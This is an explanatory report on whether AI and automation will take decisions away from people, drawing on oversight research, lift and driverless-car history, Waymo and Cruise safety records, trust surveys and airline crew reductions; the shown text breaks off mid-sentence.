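# Will AI take over more decisions from people? The evidence and the arguments

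## What it means to take people out of a decision

Automated decision-making means letting a machine make a choice that a person would otherwise make. Much of it is old and unremarkable. Thermostats control when boilers turn on, and lenders have used software to reject loan applications for decades. Newer forms use artificial intelligence (AI), especially AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out many steps towards a goal without instructions for each step. An agent can read a customer's complaint and pay out a refund, so somebody has to decide in advance whether a person must approve the refund.

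Some people who build these systems expect that requirement to disappear in one field after another. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that a number of employees at Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, think humanity will hand authority to systems far more intelligent than people, and in many cases should. Their usual example is the self-driving car. Once statistics show that it is safer than a human driver, they argue, people have good reason to drive less or stop, and the same reasoning would apply to curing disease or preventing disasters. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wants to surrender human free will. The article separates the question of machines governing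 people from that of machines doing more of people's work and deciding more things along the way. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both argued that people should keep control, which leaves open whether they will.

The counterclaim is that today's AI systems are not reliable enough for high-stakes decisions, those in which an error can cause grave or irreversible harm. Reliability here means how consistently a system succeeds across repeated and varied attempts, which can be well below its best performance. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, lists the lack of adaptive and robust ways to deploy AI among the main limits on its use in high-stakes settings.

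British financial firms have so far given AI agents little authority. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey of its kind, run with the Financial Conduct Authority, another regulator. A Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), said that 80% of responding firms had deployed AI agents and 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. About 100 firms completed the survey, and they reported on themselves. Firms may also hold back because of their lawyers or regulators, so the 2% doesn't directly measure how good the agents are. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found 75% of firms using AI, up from 58% in 2022. The Stack, a technology news site, reported from the 2024 survey that one in 50 uses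 of AI was fully autonomous, but comparing this with the 2026 figure doesn't establish a trend, because it counts uses rather than firms.

The claim that automation will keep spreading and the claim that AI is not yet reliable enough for high-stakes decisions can both be true, because the first is a forecast and the second is a judgement about the present. For example, a bank that bars an AI agent from trading in 2026 but expects to allow it in 2030 accepts both claims. They would conflict only if AI remained unreliable permanently and people waited for it to become reliable before handing over any decisions, and neither is certain.

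Whether the public will accept decisions made without people is a separate question. People may reject a machine with a better record than any human, or readily accept one whose record nobody has checked.

### In, on and out of the loop

Some of the usual vocabulary comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into three categories by how much control a person has over their firing, and the same categories fit any decision. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and no person is in a position to step in. Delegation means giving a machine the authority to make a decision, as opposed to taking its advice.

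"Human in the loop", the phrase that lawmakers and companies like best, covers several different jobs. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three fields. In aviation the person is there to prevent harm, in weapons to authorise the act, and in machine learning to provide corrections that become training data. The user of an AI agent often does all three jobs at once while also trying to complete their own work.

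*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a way to decide which functions of a system to automate and how far. It divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing and acting. Take an application for a $10,000 loan. The lender first gathers the applicant's payslips, bank statements and credit history. It then analyses them to estimate the chance of default, say 4%. Next, it compares that estimate with its policy and chooses whether to approve the loan, refuse it, or approve it at a higher rate of interest. Finally, it transfers the money or sends a letter of refusal.

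A lender can automate any of these stages without automating the others. Software might collect the documents, compute the 4% and send the money, while a loan officer makes the choice. Three of the four stages are then automatic, but there is still a human in the loop. If the software also makes the choice, while the officer monitors the approvals and can stop a payment, the officer is on the loop. If the software approves a loan overnight and sends the money before anyone arrives at work, people are out of the loop.

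The loop terms describe who controls the choice and the action, but not who controls the earlier stages. An officer who makes the choice may be relying on material that a machine prepared. If the software mistakenly attached a stranger's unpaid debts to the file, the officer sees a bad score and an orderly summary.

How much an officer on the loop can do depends on whether anyone can undo the action. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email, which is reversible, with sending one, deleting a database or executing a trade. The officer can stop a pending payment but can do very little about one that has cleared.

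### Oversight in name only

When a lender formally removes its officers from loan decisions, the change is easy to see because the procedure changes and the staff move to other work or lose their jobs. Removal is harder to see when the officers keep their jobs but can no longer influence the decisions. Suppose one officer must approve 400 loans in an eight-hour day. That allows 72 seconds for each, without a break, so the officer will approve more or less whatever the software recommends. This is nominal oversight, in which a person formally approves decisions but lacks the time, information or attention to change them.

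Human Rights Watch counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter. Even Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons, wrote that oversight would fail if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) judge oversight by whether the person has the time, information, incentives and mental engagement to contest the machine's output. They use "delegation" more broadly than this report does, for any case in which someone bases a consequential decision on an AI's answer with little checking. By that standard, people can delegate without meaning to. How often they do so is unknown, since most of the studies the paper cites measured willingness or self-reported use.

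Governments rely heavily on the formal kind of oversight. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard in American rules for public-sector AI. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide it. Requiring oversight also does harm, because it gives a false sense of security and shifts the blame for a bad system onto the person overseeing it. Where a law restricts only "solely" automated decisions, an agency can escape it by adding a reviewer who changes nothing.

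Some of the failure is psychological. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring strengthens this tendency. Mitchell and colleagues describe it as a greater readiness to agree with an AI when people see its answer before forming their own. Approval fatigue adds to the problem, as reviewers pay less attention when requests for approval pile up. But Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point to older research in which people also under-used automation, or rejected it after seeing it make a mistake. For example, a loan officer who has seen the software make two mistakes may overrule it too often.

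The deeper difficulty is that operators become less able to step in as the machines they supervise do more. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) for chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, along with the duty to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

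Manual skills and timing decay without use, and so does knowledge that nobody has needed for a year. Operators who ran a plant manually used to come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic system has had no chance to do this, and something is probably already wrong, so the job calls for more skill than usual. Monitoring the system is also hard, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

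Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the task, and it can stay hidden for years. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The remedy is practice, on simulators if necessary, so the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on training. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same irony now applies to people who supervise AI agents, though they describe the evidence for agents as still emerging.

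Bainbridge also argues that if a computer makes the decision because human judgement is not good enough, then a human has no sound basis for judging the computer's answer, and the monitor has "an impossible task". This is true when the reviewer can only repeat the machine's reasoning more slowly, but less so when the two make different mistakes. A loan officer who predicts defaults less accurately than the software can still notice that the income on the form is the employer's rather than the applicant's.

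### When review pays

Whether to keep a reviewer is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *e* be the share of decisions the machine gets wrong, *q* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, *L* the loss from each error, and *c* the cost of reviewing one decision. That cost includes the reviewer's time and also the good actions that the reviewer wrongly stops. On average a review prevents a loss of *e* × *q* × *L*, so it pays when

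*e* × *q* × *L* > *c*

The numbers below are invented.

| Error rate (*e*) | Share of errors caught (*q*) | Loss per error (*L*) | Worth of one review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | $10,000 | $5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | $10,000 | $0.50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | $1 million | $50 |

If a loan officer costs $60 an hour, $5 pays for five minutes of the officer's time, which may be enough to read a file, and fifty cents pays for thirty seconds. For the million-dollar decision, the lender can still afford fifty minutes, even though the machine is just as accurate as in the row above.

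Better AI therefore removes reviewers first from decisions where a mistake loses little money. If a review costs $5 and catches half the errors, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 justifies review only when a mistake would lose more than $10,000. If the error rate falls tenfold, that threshold rises to $100,000. Wrongly stopped actions can make review unprofitable even sooner. If the officer refuses one good loan in 200, and each refusal costs the lender $200 in lost profit, these refusals cost about $1 per decision. At the lower error rate, the review then loses money even if the officer works for free.

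Bainbridge's irony complicates this, because *q*, the chance that the reviewer catches an error, falls as errors become rarer. A reviewer who meets one error in 10,000 files will be less alert than one who meets ten. If *q* drops from 0.5 to 0.1, reviewing the million-dollar decision is worth $10 instead of $50. The lender can spend money on training and better displays to raise *q* again, but that spending counts toward *c*, the cost of review.

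The rule also compares only two options, the machine with a reviewer and the machine without one, but a lender could instead leave the whole decision to a person. Tomašev and colleagues point out that rigorous monitoring of an AI on a high-consequence task may cost so much that a human is cheaper. The reverse is true when checking is easy. A computer can verify a mathematical proof, for example, so *c* is close to zero and no person has to check it.

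### What the rule leaves out

Applying the rule requires knowing *e*, and often nobody does. To be about 95% confident that a machine errs less than once in 10,000 decisions, a tester needs roughly 30,000 error-free trials that resemble the cases the machine will face. A lender can gather that many small loans, but decisions worth millions are rarer, so the record builds up most slowly where errors cost the most. Buyers of AI also tend to know little about the systems they buy. In the 2026 British survey, as reported by 凤凰网, only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of their third-party AI systems, and 81% relied mainly on assurances from the supplier.

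An average also does not show how errors are spread over time. A rate of 1 in 10,000 might mean scattered bad loans, or software that gets every loan right for almost fourteen months and then, after a faulty update, gets every loan wrong for an hour. The rule gives both cases the same value, though a bank can absorb scattered losses and may not survive a concentrated one. The problem gets worse when many firms are involved. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the Bank of England's concern that agents at different institutions could amplify market swings by responding to similar information. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite theoretical work on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers share one algorithm and society can end up worse off even though each of them has become more accurate. They do not think this is inevitable, since people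 may ask the same model different questions or ignore its advice.

The value of a review also depends on who bears *L*. If a wrongly refused borrower loses $10,000 and the lender loses $500 of business, a lender that counts only its own loss will value the first review in the table at 25 cents. Legal liability can shift the rest of the loss to the lender, while competition may have the opposite effect. Accountability also matters in ways that are hard to measure in money. A patient can hold a doctor responsible for bad advice, but in Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno's view, someone who acted on a chatbot's answer has no recourse, through professional responsibility or otherwise. A reviewer restores some of that accountability only if they had a real chance to decide differently.

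Finally, people may want to decide for themselves even when they do it worse. Mills noted that Amodei, whom critics cast as the champion of handing over decisions, also expects people to want to keep many decisions for themselves. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, argued in religious terms that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity and not to robots or agents. A lower error rate does not weaken this kind of preference. Bainbridge expected people to remain part of automated systems partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them, though she offered no data for that. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process back to manual.

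## Lifts and driverless cars

Passengers eventually accepted lifts without operators, although Bainbridge expected the public to insist on keeping people in high-risk systems. A century ago, an operator rode in almost every busy American lift and drove it by hand. Today passengers press a button, and few think of the lift as making decisions. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, cites this precedent first in its list *Examples of Automation That Raised Eyebrows Before Becoming Mainstream*.

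### How lifts lost their operators

The operator's main control was a handle that set the car's speed and direction. An old Otis lift described by the Museum of American Heritage also has a panel showing that someone has pressed a call button, and a floor pedal that the operator had to press before the doors would open. The operator had to judge when to stop a moving car so that it was level with the landing, whether there was room for more people, and when to close the doors without catching anyone. Henn's report for American public radio, *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, describes businessmen who jumped into a departing car and sometimes fell half in and half out before the operator could stop. When New York's operators went on strike in 1920, tenants ran the lifts themselves, and several people died.

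Manufacturers automated the lift operator's tasks one at a time. Push-button lifts appeared in the 1890s. They were used in private houses and small apartment buildings, according to *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the historian Lee Gray in Elevator World. They would have been of little use in an office tower. Gray explains that they answered one call at a time and could guarantee a level stop only at fairly low speed. Passengers also had to open and close the doors themselves.

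| The operator's task | What took it over | When |
|---|---|---|
| Driving the car to a chosen floor | Push buttons | 1890s, in small buildings |
| Stopping level with the landing at high speed | Micro-levelling, in which a second motor lines the car up with the floor | Early 1920s |
| Choosing which waiting passengers to collect | Collective control, which stores the calls and answers those in the direction of travel | Mid-1920s |
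| Opening and closing the doors | Automatic doors | 1948 |
| Telling passengers what to do and calming them | Recorded voice, stop button and telephone | 1950s |

In 1925 Otis engineers designed a lift that could run with no operator, but they also designed versions that kept one. The operator of these versions pressed the floor buttons, worked the doors and started the car, and the machine did the rest. The operator's panel still had an emergency switch, a slow-speed switch and a wheel for reversing the car. Gray reads these controls as signs that the inventors were reluctant to remove the operator completely, particularly in large buildings. A 1927 newspaper article in the archive Papers Past described operators who pushed a button for the floor the passenger called out, while the lift did everything else. The car still did not move until an operator started it, but the operators had very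 little left to decide.

Much of the delay in adopting automatic lifts was probably due to engineering rather than fear. Henn gives the usual account, that the automatic lift existed by 1900 and the public needed fifty years to trust it. Gray, whom Henn interviewed, described early passengers who walked in, saw no operator and walked straight back out. But Nichols, in *The Evolution of Elevators*, dates the first operatorless lift to 1950, in the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas. Nichols worked for Otis and would have had no reason to make the company's invention look late. The two dates probably refer to different machines. A lift that a family could work at home existed around 1900, but one that could handle office crowds without an operator needed reliable automatic doors, which came later. Gray suggests that the power doors of the 1920s may have been too crude to be safe without an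 operator.

Even Joshua Shirley, a construction supervisor at the lift maker Otis, wrote in a patent filed in 1950 that operatorless lifts were not practical in busy office buildings. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* describes his alternative, in which operators at a console on the ground floor would watch each car through a camera, ask the passengers where they were going, and press the button for them.

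The fear was real, though, and manufacturers tried to reduce it. In 1954 Westinghouse installed a lift with a recorded voice in a New York office building, and Otis brought out a rival system the next year. The recording asked passengers to press a button, and if someone pressed the red emergency button, it explained how to release the button. According to Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*, a writer for *The New Yorker* who tried the Westinghouse lift reported that the public was still "leery" of self-service. Owners of big new buildings were buying automatic lifts and then paying operators to run them until tenants felt confident enough to press the buttons themselves. Henn adds that manufacturers advertised with pictures of children and grandmothers riding safely, and gave passengers a telephone for emergencies. The stop button put passengers on the loop, meaning that they could stop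 the lift but not drive it.

### Wages and the 1945 strike

Owners had a strong reason to switch to automatic lifts once their tenants' nerves had settled, because they had to pay operators every year. Gray quotes an Otis estimate from 1927 that two lifts running around the clock needed four operators, who cost about $4,000 a year in total. A 1963 news report, which Realtime 1960s reposted as *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction*, said that the Empire State Building would spend $2 million on 58 automatic lifts, dismiss 65 operators and recover the money within five years. That implies each operator cost at least $6,000 a year, six times the 1927 figure, although American prices had not quite doubled.

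Many accounts credit a strike with the shift to driverless lifts. On September 24, 1945, 11,000 lift operators and maintenance workers walked out of 975 Manhattan office buildings, as the Timaru Herald reported in *Liftmen Strike* (1945), and office workers climbed the stairs of the Empire State Building. Henn says that the strike kept one and a half million people from their work, that building owners then demanded a change, and that the industry set out to win over the public. Owners whose buildings had been unusable for a week would have listened to an offer of driverless lifts from a manufacturer such as Otis.

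The evidence that the strike caused the switch to automatic lifts is weaker than the story suggests. *Our History*, by the operators' union, 32BJ SEIU, says that the strike lasted six days and ended in a ten-year peace agreement, and does not mention automation. The first operatorless lift on Nichols's timeline was in Dallas, not New York. According to Pessimists Archive's *Chicago Union Opens Drive Against Automatic Elevators*, a Chicago union was fighting automatic lifts in 1953, and manufacturers said the city led the nation in installing them in offices. The country also had more lift operators in 1950 than in 1940. The strike probably led some New York owners to switch sooner, but automatic doors and rising wages better explain the change in the rest of the country.

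The number of lift operators fell quickly once machines could do the whole job. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex* counts about 97,000 in 1950, 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970. New York's union president said the number there fell from 35,000 to 10,000 between 1950 and 1963. James Bessen of Boston University compared the 271 occupations in the 1950 census with those of 2010 and, as Time reported, found that lift operator was the only one whose disappearance was largely due to automation. The lift is therefore an unusual precedent, because machines have taken over parts of many jobs but rarely a whole job.

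Removing the operators also raised fears of crime. The Chicago union warned tenants that an operator protected them from robbery and assault. By 1963 some young women in New York would not board a lift until half a dozen people were inside, although no police figures showed an increase in crime. Owners kept removing operators, though a few buildings installed television cameras so that a doorman could watch. Operators had provided some security just by being there, but no engineer had listed this among their tasks.

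### Driver assistance and driverless cars

Engineers distinguish several levels of automated driving, and the most important difference between them is whether anyone has to watch the road. With driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers, accelerates and brakes while a human on the loop supervises and takes over when necessary. A driverless car, such as a Waymo taxi, does all the driving within a limited area and doesn't need anyone ready to take over the wheel. Waymo's staff can give guidance remotely when a car has trouble, a little like Shirley's console on the ground floor, but they do not supervise every turn.

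Driver assistance has the weakness Bainbridge described, since it requires a person to stay alert while almost nothing happens. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the employee at the wheel was streaming a television show. A driverless car avoids this problem, but it has nobody on board to catch its mistakes.

People often confuse cars that need a driver's supervision with driverless cars. In 2023, 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without supervision, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. A crash in a supervised car can therefore damage the reputation of driverless cars.

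### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841 crashes. That implies about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers.

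| Type of crash | Expected with average human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,025 | about 185 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed | about 435 | about 78 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

Even a count as small as three is informative. If the long-run average for that many miles were as high as nine serious crashes, a count of three or fewer would occur only about 2% of the time. Nine would still be roughly 85% below the human figure.

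The human column is an estimate of what average drivers would have done in the same places. Waymo (2026) compares its cars with people driving in the same areas over the same period, and counts every crash regardless of fault. The data on its own crashes come from reports that American regulators require of companies running automated cars, according to Pulse 2.0's *Waymo*. City streets have more collisions per mile than rural highways, so comparing the cars with a national average would give the wrong answer.

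Measuring fault requires a different kind of data, so Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re built a second benchmark from more than 600,000 insurance claims over 125 billion miles of driving. The benchmark adjusts for postal area and for who was responsible, according to AndroGuider's *Waymo Develops Advanced Benchmark for Robotaxi Safety Comparison* (2026).

These comparisons are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the drivers around them. Minor injuries are easy to leave out of a report, but a deployed airbag is hard to miss, and the reduction in crashes that deploy one is also 82%. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer-reviewed. Waymo does the analysis itself but publishes enough for outsiders to check much of it.

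The limits of these figures matter more for the general question. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so a careful taxi driver would be harder to beat. Waymo drives only on urban roads it has already mapped, and nearly nine-tenths of the miles come from Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles, where it seldom snows. Deaths are too rare to compare reliably, because American roads have a little over one per 100 million miles, and average drivers would have caused about three over this distance. The comparison also covers only crashes, though a car can cause many problems without hitting anything.

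### Cruise in 2023 and the freeway ban of 2026

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was once Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about twenty feet.

Three weeks later the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It said the cars were not safe for the public and the company had misrepresented their safety. The department also said Cruise had not at first shown it the video of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. The company soon halted driverless service everywhere. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and that December General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business.

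A person started that accident, and many human drivers would also have failed to brake in time. But almost anyone would have known not to drive on with somebody under the car. The software followed a rule to clear the road, which is sensible after most collisions. The regulator wanted to know whether the car would do something like that again and whether the company would disclose it, and neither could be judged from Cruise's average crash rate.

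California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026. Fortune, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), reported that several of them had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries had resulted, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

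A table of injury crashes would not include any of this. A human driver who sees patrol cars blocking the road understands what the police want. This part of the job is easy to overlook, like the security that lift operators provided. Waymo's cars also share the same driving software, and several of them made the same mistake at that closure, where human drivers might have made different decisions from one another. But California removed the cars only from the roads where they had failed, a milder response than the one it took with Cruise.

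### What people say before they have ridden

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring club, has asked American drivers about self-driving cars nearly every year since 2016. Three-quarters were afraid to ride in one that year, and *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (Automotive Fleet, 2017) reported the same proportion a year later. In late 2017 the figure fell to 63%, and Korosec (2018), in *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars*, reported AAA's estimate that 20 million more drivers would now trust one. By spring 2018 it was back up to 73%. Hawkins, in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*, linked the rise to several well-publicised crashes, two of them fatal. The fatal crashes involved an Uber car in Arizona and a Tesla on Autopilot, both with a person at the wheel.

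Fear later fell to 55% in 2022 and rose to 68% in 2023, when just 9% said they would trust such a car, according to CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*. Cruise's accident in San Francisco can't explain that rise, because AAA published the result in March, seven months before the accident. The next survey, taken after Cruise lost its permits, put fear slightly lower, at 66%. In January 2025 it was 61%, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025), and Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* put trust at 13%. Fear dropped by only 14 percentage points in nine years, with swings nearly as large along the way, while driverless taxis went from an experiment to a business.

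Most of those drivers had never been in a driverless car. More people say they would use one when surveys describe it as safe. *Consumer Knowledge and Acceptance of Driving Automation*, which covers five years of American surveys and 17,548 respondents, found continued hesitance, but willingness rose sharply when people imagined that they could no longer drive or had some assurance of safety. *Consumer Comfort with Vehicle Automation*, by Lee, Seppelt and colleagues, gives figures from a 2018 survey of 3,505 vehicle owners. About 40% were willing to use a self-driving car, rising to 58% if they could no longer drive themselves and 65% if the car drove as safely as they did. The sample was richer, older and better educated than the country's population, so the differences between these percentages are more useful than the percentages themselves.

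Waymo's record hasn't produced that 65%, perhaps partly because people don't know about it. Nearly 23% of the respondents in 2018 thought they could already buy a self-driving car, and another 29% weren't sure. People may also be applying a different standard from Waymo, which compares its cars with the average driver. The survey asked people to compare the car with themselves, and most drivers consider themselves better than average.

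Lee and colleagues also found that opinion became more divided between 2017 and 2018, apparently in response to the same news. The share who were comfortable with full self-driving rose from 13% to 17%, but the share who wanted no automation, or only emergency features, rose from about 13% to 20%. People aged 25 to 44 became more accepting, while the oldest group became less so.

People may view driverless cars more favourably where the cars already operate. Waymo reported that nearly three in four of some 200 Phoenix residents supported self-driving cars on local roads, but it surveyed people who called themselves well informed about the technology. CarSifu's *Americans don't trust self-driving cars, says US survey* also suggests that people may trust driverless vehicles more in cities with more exposure to them. Living near the cars could explain this, but so could the companies' choice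 of cities, since they have good reason to start where they expect support.

### What happens when people ride, and when the machine errs

Experiments can separate the effect of riding from the kind of person who chooses to ride. *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (Proctor, 2023) describes five small trials at Jaguar Land Rover. Participants sat alone in a driverless pod that went no faster than about 6 miles an hour. It had an emergency stop button and a two-way radio, similar to the equipment that reassured lift passengers in the 1950s. In the simplest trial, 20 people took eight rides of about four minutes each, and the trust they reported after each ride rose steadily. In another, six people took 24 rides over three days, and their trust was still rising at the end.

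Proctor then staged a fault. On the fifth of nine rides, the pod drove 25 participants towards what looked like a solid wall, stopped abruptly about 15 centimetres away and lost power. Their trust fell sharply, but within two more rides it was higher than before the fault. Another 25 participants experienced the same fault on their first ride. Their trust fell by about as much but took around seven more rides to return to its starting level. After nine rides, both groups reported equal trust.

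Early mistakes therefore damage trust more than late ones, at least in a slow pod on a test site. The groups were small, nobody faced much danger, and the trials did not follow people for weeks afterwards. People who have been in a real crash may well not take seven more rides.

Other research gives less reason to expect people to hand decisions to machines. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would perform. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on the accuracy of a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the model at work were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They had also seen it make mistakes, and they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made larger ones. People who have not seen an algorithm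 err can trust it more than they trust a person. *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, found that people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm.

Trust can even keep falling while a machine improves. In an experiment at Dalhousie University, researchers gave people an automated aid that started out right half the time and became perfectly reliable over 300 trials, but trust in it declined until the end. Nobody told the participants how well the aid was doing, and the researchers suspect that people learned early to ignore it and then stopped checking it.

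This helps reconcile the experiments. Every passenger in Proctor's pod could tell that a ride had gone well, because they ended up safely back where they had started. The people at Dalhousie got no such feedback. Most Americans are in a similar position with driverless cars. They hear about the woman the Cruise taxi dragged, but aren't told about the thousands of rides that end uneventfully every day. If this explanation is right, better statistics will change opinion slowly, and trust will grow mainly among people who ride in the cars.

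People are also more willing to use an algorithm when they have a little control over it. In later experiments, reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let participants adjust an imperfect model's forecasts. Many more people chose to use the model, and the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. The red button in the lift may have worked for the same reason, since it reassured people who never had to press it.

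### How far the comparison holds

A lift moves along one fixed path in a shaft that nobody else uses. It can stop between floors, open its doors at the wrong time or fall, and engineers can build a separate safety device for each of these failures. In 1852, Elisha Otis invented a brake that catches a falling lift, decades before anyone tried to remove the operator. A driverless car shares the road with cyclists, fire engines and people in costume, and engineers cannot list in advance everything it will meet.

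Stopping is also nearly always safe in a lift. Passengers may be stuck for an hour but are unlikely to be hurt, so one red button was enough. A car that stops dead in a fast lane is dangerous, and so is one that moves off at the wrong moment, as happened in San Francisco. The car has to choose the less dangerous option, a decision the driver used to make.

The comparison is weakest on consent. A nervous passenger in 1954 could take the stairs or wait for a lift with an operator, but a pedestrian cannot avoid meeting a driverless car at a crossing. The pedestrian also gains nothing directly from the ride, and may reasonably demand a higher standard than the car's passenger does. A regulator normally puts that demand to the company. Building owners decided for themselves when to dismiss their operators, but Waymo needs California's permission to run driverless cars there, and the state can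 withdraw it.

Lifts and driverless cars also differ in whether people trusted the machine before its operator was removed. Lift owners often kept operators in automatic lifts until the tenants seemed ready to do without them, and the tenants became ready by riding in the lifts. Waymo removed its drivers while most of the country was still afraid, because a taxi company needs only some people to be willing to ride. In AAA's January 2025 poll, 53% of drivers said that they would not ride in a self-driving vehicle at all. Waymo can fill its cars from the other 47%, and each ride that goes well makes the next one easier to sell.

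## Airline cockpits

Airline passengers can't choose how many people fly the plane, whereas someone who distrusts driverless cars can take an ordinary taxi. Regulators set the minimum crew, and few people buying a ticket know what it is. On long routes, the minimum has fallen from five to two since the 1940s. Manufacturers now want to lower it to one for part of the flight, but European regulators have so far not agreed.

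### From five people to two

An airliner crossing an ocean in the late 1940s often had five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. The radio operator exchanged messages with the ground in Morse code. That job disappeared once voice radio worked over long distances, because the pilots could then talk to controllers themselves.

The navigator calculated the plane's position from the stars, radio beacons, and its speed and heading. Doppler radar, which measures speed over the ground, did part of this work in the 1960s, and inertial navigation took over the rest from about 1970. An inertial system starts from a known position and calculates later ones from the plane's measured accelerations. The pilots still have to connect the autopilot to it. In 1983 the crew of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 probably left the autopilot holding a fixed compass heading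 instead of following the inertial system. Nobody in the cockpit noticed the error in the more than five hours before a Soviet fighter shot the plane down, killing all 269 people on board. A navigator would very likely have noticed, having no other job to do.

The flight engineer's job lasted longest. The engineer sat behind the pilots at a panel of dials and managed the engines, fuel, hydraulics, electricity and cabin pressure. Designers simplified these systems, let computers run many of them, and replaced the dials with screens that show faults as they occur and list what to do about them.

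American rules required a flight engineer on every airliner above 80,000 pounds until 1965, when the regulator began judging each design by its workload instead. Boeing then built the 737 for two pilots. Pilots' unions objected, and United Airlines carried a third crew member on its 737s for more than a decade, though that person had little to do. Lift owners had similarly paid operators to ride in automatic lifts.

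The dispute over crew size peaked in 1981, when the main American pilots' union threatened a national stoppage over the next generation of aircraft. President Reagan appointed a three-member task force, and the union agreed to accept its verdict. In July the task force concluded that two people could fly the new planes safely and that safety did not justify a third. Boeing converted about thirty 767s that it had already built with three-person cockpits. By 1989 even a new version of the 747 needed only two pilots.

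Fatal accidents per flight have fallen steeply since then. Engines, radar and training improved over the same years, so although the record shows that two pilots are safe enough, a third might have made flying safer still. Passengers took little notice of the change, but many are reluctant to fly with no pilot at all. When the bank UBS surveyed about 8,000 people in 2017, 54% said they were unlikely to take a pilotless flight and 17% said they were likely to.

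### The plan to let one pilot sleep

European rules require two pilots at the controls of any commercial jet, and of any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The rules already make an exception for naps of up to 45 minutes, which one pilot may take in the seat while the other flies. The pilot who napped must then wait 20 minutes before taking control. The longest flights carry a third or fourth pilot so that the pilots can take turns sleeping properly.

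Aircraft manufacturers asked EASA to consider something in between, called extended minimum-crew operations. One pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. EASA hired Dutch and German aerospace research centres to find out whether this would be as safe as having two pilots awake. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, set out how it would work:

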